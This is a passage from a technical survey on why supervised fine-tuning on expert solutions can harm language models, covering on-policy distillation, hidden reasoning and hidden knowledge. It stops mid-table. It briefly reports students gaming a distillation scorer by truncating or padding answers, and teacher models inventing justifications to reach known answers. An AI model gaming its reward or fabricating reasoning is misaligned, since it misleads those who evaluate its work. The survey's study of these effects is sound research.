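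$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is expected reward rather than cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The formula does not include the number of steps. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the expert with 95% confidence, whether a solution takes 100 steps or 100,000. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so these numbers mean little for language models, but it is still instructive that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

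The log losses on a solution's tokens add up to the negative log-probability of the whole solution, so training fits complete solutions, not just isolated steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same on the expert's path as on the learner's. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses at most 1% of the reward, even if it never recovers from an error.

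When the expert's choices are partly random, the error falls more slowly as demonstrations are added, but it still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on these guarantees in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had reached a similar worst-case conclusion about DAgger.

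As the theory predicts, longer episodes did not widen the gap between learner and expert in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. But the gap grew with length on a language task, in which a Transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complex network to close longer sequences. This is consistent with their guarantee, because a more complex expert requires a larger set of candidate policies and so more demonstrations.

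### An expert the model cannot represent

The guarantee fails if no setting of the learner's weights reproduces the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case, which statisticians call misspecification. They measure how far a model $P$ is from the expert $Q$ by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole answers:

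$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

The squared distance $D^2$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no answers in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's expected reward is at most $D$ below the expert's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training with the log loss can settle on a model whose squared distance is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows with $T$, the number of tokens in the answer. For example, if the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the trained model's could be 0.1 at 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The maximum loss of reward would then rise from 1 percentage point to about 32.

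For example, suppose an expert always writes one particular 1,000-token solution to each problem, and training can produce only one of two models. Model A reproduces 999 out of every 1,000 solutions exactly, but gives each token of the remaining one a probability of 1%. Model B gives every token of every solution a probability of 99.6%. The average loss per solution is 4.6 for A, all of it from the one solution it fits badly, and 4.0 for B, so training selects B. But A writes the expert's solution 99.9% of the time, while B does so less than 2% of the time, because its small errors add up over 1,000 tokens.

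A different statistical method, which compares candidate models on whole solutions, avoids this dependence on length but requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method built from separate losses for each token must, in the worst case, multiply the error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T$. Their proof also covers some methods that train on situations the learner itself reaches, so training a model on its own mistakes does not fully solve misspecification. The worst case is rather artificial, though, because it gives the learner a separate policy for each step, which language models don't have, and the best available model is already extremely close to the expert.

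Misspecification matters here because a model may be unable to fully imitate an expert whose solutions it would almost never write. Low probability alone doesn't prevent imitation, since a model with 4 billion parameters can memorise 256 solutions, however improbable they were at first. But the model may be unable to represent the expert's way of solving new problems, either because the network is too small or because the expert relied on something that the text leaves out. Rohatgi and colleagues mention both possibilities, giving the examples of powerful teachers distilled into weaker students and robots that lack information the expert had. Neither they nor Foster and colleagues tested models on human mathematics, so it remains uncertain how often expert solutions depend on a method that the model cannot represent.

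Foster and colleagues give an example in which practice on one's own mistakes clearly helps. In a two-step task, the expert's first step follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple rule at the second step can correct a bad first step. A learner that sees only the expert's demonstrations has to master the complicated pattern, which takes a great many demonstrations. DAgger needs only a few, because it can learn the correction without mastering the first step. An expert's inspired first step in a proof may be similar, in that a model can't imitate it but could learn to notice and repair a worse first step of its own.

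Compounding error explains why an imitator falls short of its expert better than it explains why a model becomes worse than it was. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already continuing from its own text before SFT, and it solved more AIME problems then. The account needs a further step, perhaps that SFT moved the model from a style in which it had learned to handle its own mistakes to one in which it had not. Expert-written beginnings also can't be the whole problem. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on either 50 solutions from QwQ or 50 from humans. Someone else wrote the beginnings in both cases, yet the model learned far more from QwQ's solutions.

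### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers, adapts DAgger to language models, and Thinking Machines name DAgger as an inspiration for their version. Their loss is the reverse KL added up along the student's text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

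Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of problems, and the program stores the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass, which yields its own probability for each of the same tokens.
3. The program scores each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

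A token scores +1.1 if the student gave it a probability of 20% and the teacher 60%, and −3.9 if the student gave it 50% and the teacher 1%. Each score ignores the token's effect on later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) shows that this simplification biases the update but makes it much less noisy, since the worst-case variance grows with $T^2$ instead of $T^4$.

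Thinking Machines illustrate the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, treated the question as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

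In DAgger the expert supplies the right action, whereas here the teacher only scores the action the student chose. Song and Zheng point out that lowering the probability of a bad token does not show the student which token would be better, and that the method does little to directly raise the probability of a token the student almost never writes. The method also needs a teacher that can assign probabilities to any text the student produces. A collection of human solutions can't do that, although in self-distillation the model itself can be the teacher when given one of those solutions.

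The best-known results come from the Qwen3 technical report, which Thinking Machines quotes. The student model had 8 billion parameters and had already undergone off-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond, science questions (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

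On-policy distillation gave a better result than RL with a tenth of the compute, probably because the teacher's feedback is denser. The student writes the text in both methods, so this isn't evidence that training a model on its own mistakes is better than imitation.

The replication by Thinking Machines offers a more relevant comparison. SFT on 400,000 problems with solutions by QwQ-32B brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 problems. Thinking Machines estimate that reaching 70% by continuing SFT would have taken about 2 million problems and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. However, that estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and the two methods used different teachers, QwQ-32B for SFT and Qwen3-8B for distillation. Both projects also began with extensive SFT on another model's text, which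 produced most of the student's improvement.

### Changing only who writes the text

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the first view's central claim in an experiment. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student, and separately varied the source of the training text, the direction of KL in the loss, and the learning rate. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 1.5 billion parameters.

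Who wrote the text made almost no difference. Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting scored 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. The direction of KL mattered more, with forward KL scoring 71% to 73% in every setting and reverse KL anywhere from 35% to 72%. The researchers also blended the two models' probabilities to produce text ranging from typical of the teacher to typical of the student. Forward KL worked well across the whole range, while reverse KL did better on text closer to the student's own, at least at the lower learning rate.

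Much of the reported benefit of on-policy text may depend on pairing it with reverse KL, because its gradient differs from forward KL's. In forward KL, the gradient on each token's score is the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's, so it is present wherever the two differ and never exceeds 1 in size. In reverse KL, the gradient shrinks toward zero for tokens the student hardly ever writes, and can become very large for tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher gives almost none.

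The teachers' answers in these experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. On longer mathematical solutions, averaging 622 tokens, on-policy text with reverse KL scored highest, though with only one run per setting. On-policy text also helped students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles to solve four-number ones, raising pass@k by 10 to 15 points. That advantage did not reliably last after further RL on the four-number puzzles, and some of the best final results came from off-policy students that had started near 0%. These results give the first view some support where solutions are longer or problems are harder, but the students are much smaller than the models that SFT on expert solutions clearly harmed.

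### When the teacher's scores mislead

Training on the student's own text depends on the teacher's scores, which may be unreliable when the student's mistakes lead to text that the teacher would never have written either. Fu and colleagues found this when distilling OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the student got stuck repeating itself. Once the repetition began, the teacher also assigned each repeated token a high probability, so the scores did little to discourage the loop.

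On-policy distillation had two further problems. Most tokens received negative scores, so the few positive ones, often filler words, had too much influence. The two models also sometimes split the same text into different tokens, which made harmless formatting look like a mistake. On five mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 28.2% before training and the teacher 56.0%. Standard on-policy distillation brought the student to 36.4%, and ignoring the mismatched formatting tokens raised that to 40.7%. Comparing the models over several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student wrote, gave 41.7%, the best result, which closed about half the gap between student and teacher.

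The problem gets worse as answers get longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher continued student answers of more than 16,000 tokens that had been cut off at various points. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it continued after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In the terms of the earlier bound, this teacher could not easily repair the student's errors, so $u$ was large and the bound no longer guaranteed that total error would grow only in proportion to length. Some of the decline may reflect answers that were nearly finished, but training showed a similar pattern. With a student and teacher of 1.5 billion parameters each, limiting answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late on, and in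 the 15,000-token run the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning.

A teacher can also reason too differently from its student. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores: Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning switched off, and Qwen3-4B-Base after RL. The RL-trained teacher agreed more with the student from the start about which tokens were likely, and it produced a better student. The other teacher's agreement with its student eventually caught up, but its student's scores did not.

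Outscoring the student doesn't make a teacher useful either. A 1.5-billion-parameter student closed more than 80% of the gap to a teacher that was the same model after RL, but gained nothing from a slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher from its own family. Yet the scores the larger teacher gave the student's answers separated correct from incorrect ones just as well. Li and colleagues suspect that these scores pulled in conflicting directions within each answer and partly cancelled out, though they did not test this. When they used the same 7-billion-parameter model to teach the small model that had already been through RL, the small model lost its RL gains, even though its teacher outscored it.

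*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that a large gap between student and teacher can steer training away from correct answers. It reports that students may learn to exploit the scoring by cutting answers short or padding them, and that limiting extreme scores reduces the problem. It concludes that on-policy distillation helps a student find correct reasoning more efficiently but does not extend the limits of what the student can do.

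Li and colleagues' main remedy for a mismatch in reasoning is to start with off-policy training. They used SFT to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions written by Qwen3-4B, then switched to on-policy distillation. This gave better results throughout than on-policy distillation alone. A student far from its teacher may therefore need to imitate the teacher's text before feedback on its own text helps much. If the teacher's text is hard to learn from, the original difficulty returns.

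## Second view: human text leaves out what the model needs

If a student has to imitate its teacher's text before feedback on its own text helps much, it matters why some text is hard to imitate. One explanation is that a finished human text leaves out some of the work its author did to produce it. A mathematician may fill pages with failed attempts and side calculations before writing a half-page proof for readers who can reconstruct the rest.

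Human text may skip steps that the model could carry out if it wrote them down, or it may rely on knowledge that the author had and the model lacks. Writing more reasoning can restore the skipped steps, but not facts that the model has no way to work out.

### A skipped step

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 230 and an area of 3,196, and the problem asks for its longer side. A textbook solution might read:

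> Let the sides be x and y. Then x + y = 115 and xy = 3196. Solving, we obtain x = 68 and y = 47, so the longer side is 68.

The words "solving, we obtain" hide several lines:

1. Since y = 115 − x, we have x(115 − x) = 3196.
2. Rearranging gives x² − 115x + 3196 = 0.
3. The discriminant is 115² − 4 × 3196 = 13,225 − 12,784 = 441.
4. Its square root is 21, so x = (115 ± 21)/2, which is 68 or 47.

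In SFT, the model reads everything up to "x =" and immediately has to give 68 a high probability. A Transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token. Writing out the omitted steps would spread the calculation over dozens of tokens and let the model use each intermediate result.

Suppose the model gives 68 a 2% probability when it must answer immediately, but reaches 68 nine times in ten when it can write out the working first. SFT on the textbook solution trains only the immediate answer. The loss on that token is −log 0.02, or about 3.9, and the upward push on its score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Training can reduce this loss by memorising 68 for this rectangle. It can also teach the model to state some plausible number after "solving, we obtain". The model may then do this on new problems where it would previously have written out the quadratic. This would explain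 how SFT can make a model worse, which compounding error alone does not explain well.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes a similar problem with a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures of similarity, including KL divergence, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. Similarly, the textbook author never writes out the quadratic, so a model that needs to write it out gets no credit for doing so when it imitates the author.

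As a remedy, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person do the task in a way the learner can copy. An AI evaluator tries to tell the person from the learner, and the person tries to fool it while still completing the task. The learner can then acquire only what it and the person can both do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. The volunteers who wrote out their reasoning for Du and colleagues tried something similar, but without an evaluator to guide them.

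### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Another approach is to have a model guess the missing reasoning. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the thoughts behind a passage as a hidden variable. If $x$ is the passage and $z$ a possible train of thought leading to it, then

$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

Ordinary pretraining fits $p(x)$ directly. Ruan and colleagues instead split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each chunk. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model with no special training in mathematics, on the chunks together with these thoughts. The thoughts came before the chunk about half the time. Otherwise they came after it, so that the model also learned to infer thoughts from text.

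| Training text | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of original text, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Training with the inferred thoughts helped the model more than training on 17 times as much original text. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, since it is a much stronger model. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so its knowledge doesn't easily explain the gap between the last two rows. Matching each thought to its passage also mattered. When Ruan and colleagues mixed thoughts with unrelated passages, the scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K.

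TinyLlama could also write useful thoughts itself, after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. It wrote four candidates for each passage, and the program drew one of them with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it makes the passage more likely, but a low one if it would hardly ever occur to the model in advance. Training on the chosen thoughts improved the model over three rounds.

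These experiments show that a weak model learns more from text when it also sees plausible reasoning behind it, but they don't show that leaving the reasoning out can harm a model that already reasons well.

### An expert that gives only its actions

Some experts leave out every step. A poker solver, for example, computes how often to fold, call or raise in each situation without giving any reasons in words. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, had Qwen3-8B supply the reasons:

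1. The model sees a situation and a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations.
2. The program scores each explanation $z$ by how much it helps the model predict the expert's action $y$ in situation $x$.
3. The program keeps up to two explanations with the highest positive scores.
4. SFT trains the model to write those explanations, followed by the expert's exact action probabilities.

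The score is

$$\Delta(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 20% without the explanation and 60% with it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Yang and colleagues prepared the model with reasoning examples from a stronger language model, then ran this procedure for three rounds. They compared it with direct imitation of the actions and with expert iteration, in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's action and trains on its most successful attempts.

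| Test on new situations | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop Hold'em poker (KL to the expert, lower is better) | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| Leduc poker with unseen cards (KL, lower is better) | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Stacking simulated cubes (share placed correctly) | 39.8% | 43.6% | 57.8% |

For the cubes, the experts were stronger language models, and the program scored explanations by a simpler check of whether they led to the expert's action. Choosing explanations at random instead of by score gave worse results on Leduc poker, so more reasoning was not enough by itself. However, LeAct trained on twice as many examples per round as expert iteration, because it also trained the model to write explanations from the expert's choice.

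In the smallest poker game, with about 4,000 situations, direct imitation worked well enough because the model could memorise the expert's choices. Explanations became more valuable in larger games, where the model could not memorise them. The explanations also didn't need to resemble the expert's own process, which in poker consists of repeated numerical updates. When human text skips steps, it may therefore be enough to find reasoning that leads the model to the same conclusion.

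### Copying someone who knows the code

Missing knowledge is a different problem. Suppose a learner watches recordings of 1,000 people, each opening a safe with a four-digit code from memory. The safes look alike and their codes are random. Unless the learner memorises the recordings, its loss is lowest when it gives all 10,000 codes the same probability. On a new safe, it types four digits straight away and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. It doesn't look for a note of the code or ask the owner, because nobody in the recordings needed to.

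If $k$ is what the expert knows and the learner can't see, the best imitation of expert $\pi_\star$ is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\pi_\star(a \mid x, k)$$

Although each owner acts with certainty, averaging over all the owners produces only a guess. More recordings of other safes don't help, because the formula already describes a learner with unlimited data.

Christiano treats such hidden information as a minor difficulty for imitation, since a learner can predict the person's behaviour from whatever information it does have. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show why prediction isn't enough once the learner has to act. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model of the expert's behaviour correctly gives each box a probability of one half. But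 in every recorded case the opened box contained the prize:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{expert opens box 1}) = 1$$

When the model itself picks box 1 at random, it applies the same rule and assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They avoid it by treating the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize is.

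The same could happen in a proof. A careful author writes "by a known result, the minimum is 12" only if such a result exists. A model that imitates the sentence by guessing may then treat its guess as established and build the rest of the proof on it.

Experiments on factual questions support this account of hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions and varied how many of the answers it could already give. The model learned new answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to make mistakes about facts it had previously answered correctly. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model responds to unfamiliar questions much as it was fine-tuned to respond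 to other unfamiliar questions. It guessed confidently if the fine-tuning data gave confident answers to them, and declined to answer if the data gave "I don't know."

The more recent work by Xue and colleagues suggests further pretraining on documents about the missing facts as a remedy, since it helped far more than extra epochs of SFT. Both the older and newer results concern facts a model can look up or recall, so it is less clear how far they apply to a mathematical technique.

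Practicing on its own attempts helps a learner only if those attempts can reveal the missing information. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proves that on-policy imitation does better than off-policy imitation when the learner can gradually work out what the expert knew. If a safe clicked at each correct digit, an on-policy learner could learn to use the clicks to correct wrong guesses. An off-policy learner would see no wrong digits in the recordings, and would treat its own guesses as though an expert had made them. If the safe were silent, neither learner would have anything to work with. On several simulated control tasks, giving off-policy learners access to the history of an episode made them perform worse. In mathematics, checking a guess against the original equations can provide the same kind of feedback as the clicks.

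### Having the model expand the expert's solution

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Ethan Mendes, Jungsoo Park and Alan Ritter combine an expert's knowledge with the model's own way of writing. Their method, DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning), first has the model expand a human solution. The model receives the problem and the solution, with instructions to reason as if solving the problem for the first time and to derive every result from scratch. In one example, the expert uses the fact that an angle is acute without saying why, and the expanded version includes the reason. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length by default, the expanded solutions averaged about four times the length of the originals.

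This worked less well for Qwen3, a thinking model. Its expansions often mentioned the reference solution, and they contained few self-corrections because the solution kept the model from making mistakes. Mendes and colleagues therefore used two copies of the model to generate each expansion token by token. The student copy is given only the problem and proposes each token. The teacher copy is also given the expert solution. It accepts the proposed token if it assigns that token a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise samples its own.

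Suppose the teacher gives 90% to the next word of a calculation and 10% to a remark about the reference solution, while the student proposes the calculation 95% of the time. The remark now appears only if the student proposes something else and the teacher then chooses the remark, so its probability drops from 10% to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The rule therefore makes the teacher's confident choices more consistent. Where the teacher is unsure and gives no token as much as 80%, every proposal fails and the student has no influence on the text.

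### Invented justifications

Expanding a solution fills in skipped steps but creates a new problem, because the teacher model that expands it has already been given the answer. In the rectangle example, suppose the teacher miscalculates 4 × 3,196 as 12,874. The discriminant becomes 351, and its square root is about 18.7. A model without the answer would get an awkward length for the side and might check its arithmetic. The teacher was given 68 as the side, so it may write that the root is 21 and carry on. Mendes and colleagues call such steps rationalization shortcuts. In an example they give, the model ignores the irrational part of a result to reach the known answer.

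Checking the final answer does little to catch these steps. Suppose half of all attempts contain sound reasoning. If the model can't see the answer, sound reasoning might lead to the correct answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 5% of the time, so 95% of the attempts with correct answers are sound. If the model can see the answer, nearly all attempts end correctly whether or not the reasoning is sound. Only about half of the attempts with correct answers are then sound.

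SFT on such text trains the student to reach conclusions that only the teacher could have known. Ruan and colleagues' weighting partly guards against this by giving less weight to thoughts that come to the model only in hindsight. LeAct drops that part of the weighting. Instead, it gives the model only a rough description of the expert's choice and tests whether each explanation helps the model predict the exact choice. Yang and colleagues checked that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities did not score higher than the others.

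DAIL uses a second reference model to discourage the student from imitating shortcuts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_T) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_N)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher, which is given the full solution. The negative reference $\pi_N$ is the same original model, but it is given only a list of intermediate results from the solution and the final answer, if there is one, so it tends to jump from one result to the next. The loss pulls the student towards the teacher and, more weakly, pushes it away from the negative reference. Mendes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

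If the student could fit every position perfectly, the loss would be lowest at

$$\pi_\theta \propto \big(\pi_T / \pi_N^{\gamma}\big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the teacher derives a result half the time and jumps to it the other half, while the negative reference jumps 90% of the time. The student would then derive the result about 56% of the time. The correction at any one token is fairly small, and it depends on the negative reference making the same kinds of jumps as the teacher.

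### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 AIME problems and their solutions from an online community. The model had failed to solve each problem in 32 attempts. They tested the trained model on three sets of contest problems.

| Training (pass@1 / pass@128, in %) | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
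| RL on the 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| RL, then RL with hints | 8.0 / 30.8 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 11.0 / 46.7 |
| RL on over 40,000 other problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| DAIL | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

DAIL had the highest pass@128 on all three tests, but it did not make a typical single attempt more likely to succeed. The largest gain on these tests was 11.6 points on AIME, or 22% of the starting score. The claimed gain of up to 31% presumably comes from the experiments with Qwen3.

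SFT on the human solutions made the model worse than the untrained one on these tests. So did SFT on reasoning that the model invented after seeing only the final answer, an approach taken from STaR. Changing the randomness of the untrained model's sampling did not match DAIL's gains. SFT on either the original or the expanded solutions did best on the 417 training problems, but DAIL scored higher on new problems. *InT* found a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Both results fit the idea that SFT taught the models particular answers and jumps in reasoning that didn't carry over to new problems.

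There is weaker evidence that the contrastive part of the loss helps. On BeyondAIME, pass@128 was 41.0% for the untrained model, 44.0% for matching the teacher without the contrastive part, and 46.0% for the full method. The test has 100 problems, so the last two scores differ by two problems. As a check, the student was also moved towards the negative reference, which reduced the score to 38.1%.

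Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team. Standard RL can't use such problems because a proof has no final answer to check. The trained models did about as well as the untrained ones while using half as many reasoning tokens, when both were limited to between 512 and 4,096 tokens per problem. These limits are tight, since thinking models can write tens of thousands of tokens. To save computation, Mendes and colleagues cut the expanded proofs off after 256 tokens, so the Qwen3 models trained only on how a proof begins. Filling in gaps later in the proofs therefore can't explain their improvement.

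Tests outside mathematics showed a pattern similar to that in the first table. On small maze puzzles, DAIL raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.6% and its pass@128 from 96% to 100%. RL raised pass@1 much further, to 43.5%, but cut pass@128 to 48%. On a set of hard health questions, DAIL left the overall score unchanged.

The model also needs to be fairly capable already. On BeyondAIME, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 24% both before and after DAIL, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. For a model of the same size and family that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, pass@128 rose from 45% to 57%. One would expect this if knowledge is missing as well as steps, because an expanded solution is of limited use when the model expanding it can't follow the original.

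### Other attempts at rewriting

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote the solutions to a larger and more varied collection of about 48,000 problems. The model first tried each problem ten times, and the researchers kept one correct solution if there was one. Otherwise, the model read the reference solution and tried to solve the problem again in its own words, up to ten times. The researchers kept the reference solution in the training set only if all of these attempts also ended in a wrong answer.

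| Average over five mathematics tests (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on the original solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT after rewriting | 30.3 | 19.1 |

SFT on the original solutions made the Llama model worse, while SFT on the rewritten ones improved it. But for more than half the problems, the "rewritten" solution was one the model had written without help. To separate the effect of these solutions from that of the retellings, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a variant of SFT that gives improbable tokens less weight. The model averaged 36.6% after training on the original solutions, 38.8% when its own solutions were substituted where available, and 42.0% when retellings were substituted too. The retellings therefore added about 3 points, even though some of them may have contained invented justifications that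 the check on final answers did not catch.

Rewriting expert solutions failed in *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The model restated the solutions in its own words during RL, and the program added these restatements to the model's rollouts. They often drifted from the original meaning, especially in problems with many steps. Yet each one received the reward that the expert's solution had earned, even if its reasoning had gone wrong. Accuracy on held-out problems declined during training. Liu and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, and they used the rewrites in RL, not SFT, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Mind the Gap*. The difference in checking may matter more. Zhao and colleagues discarded any retelling with a wrong final answer, while *SuperRL* rewarded rewrites without checking them again.

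### Complete reasoning that still does harm

Rewriting a solution makes it more complete, but also more like the model's own writing. Experiments that mainly changed completeness give this view less support. Spelling out the steps of human solutions barely helped Mistral-7B in a test by Ren and colleagues, and the detailed human reasoning that Du and colleagues collected did not help Qwen2.5-32B.

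Training on text with long, explicit reasoning can also harm a model. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 5,383 long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, then tested them on seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The average score fell from 27.9% to 19.2% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 44.4% to 33.7% for the model with 1.5 billion, and from 50.4% to 43.7% for the model with 3 billion.

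Wu and colleagues then estimated, at each step of a solution, how often the small model could continue from there to the correct answer. Its chances typically rose over the early steps and later dropped sharply. The researchers let the small model take over before the drop and kept only the solutions it finished correctly. SFT on these solutions brought the scores back to slightly above the untrained level, at 28.1%, 44.6% and 51.5%. Part of this recovery may come from discarding the hardest problems, since only about a third of the solutions remained for the smallest model. Still, QwQ's solutions already spelled out their reasoning at length. If they left out anything these models needed, it was something a larger model did not need.

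## Third view: fitting improbable text overwrites what the model already does well

Small Qwen models got worse after training on QwQ's long solutions, although those solutions spelled out their reasoning. A third explanation for such losses is the size of the change that training has to make. SFT makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, and those updates alter the same network that the model's other abilities depend on. Correct and complete text can therefore damage those abilities if it is far from what the model would write.

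### The weight hidden in the SFT gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make this idea more precise by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL. An RL update averages over answers sampled from the model and multiplies each answer's contribution by its reward $r$:

$$\nabla J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

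An SFT update follows $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$ for a single given answer $y^\star$. This equals a sum over all possible answers in which only $y^\star$ counts. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

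SFT is therefore RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly, a reward of 0 for anything else, and an extra weight equal to 1 divided by the answer's probability. An answer with probability 0.5 has a weight of 2, and an answer with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100.

A weight of 100 makes up for the fact that the model would sample that target only once in a hundred tries, so it does not mean that the model gets 100 times the usual push. The table shows the average upward push on the score of a single target token. If the model gives that token probability $p$, the push is $p(1-p)$ in RL without the extra weight and $1-p$ in SFT.

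| Probability of target token | Implicit weight | Push without the weight | Push in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
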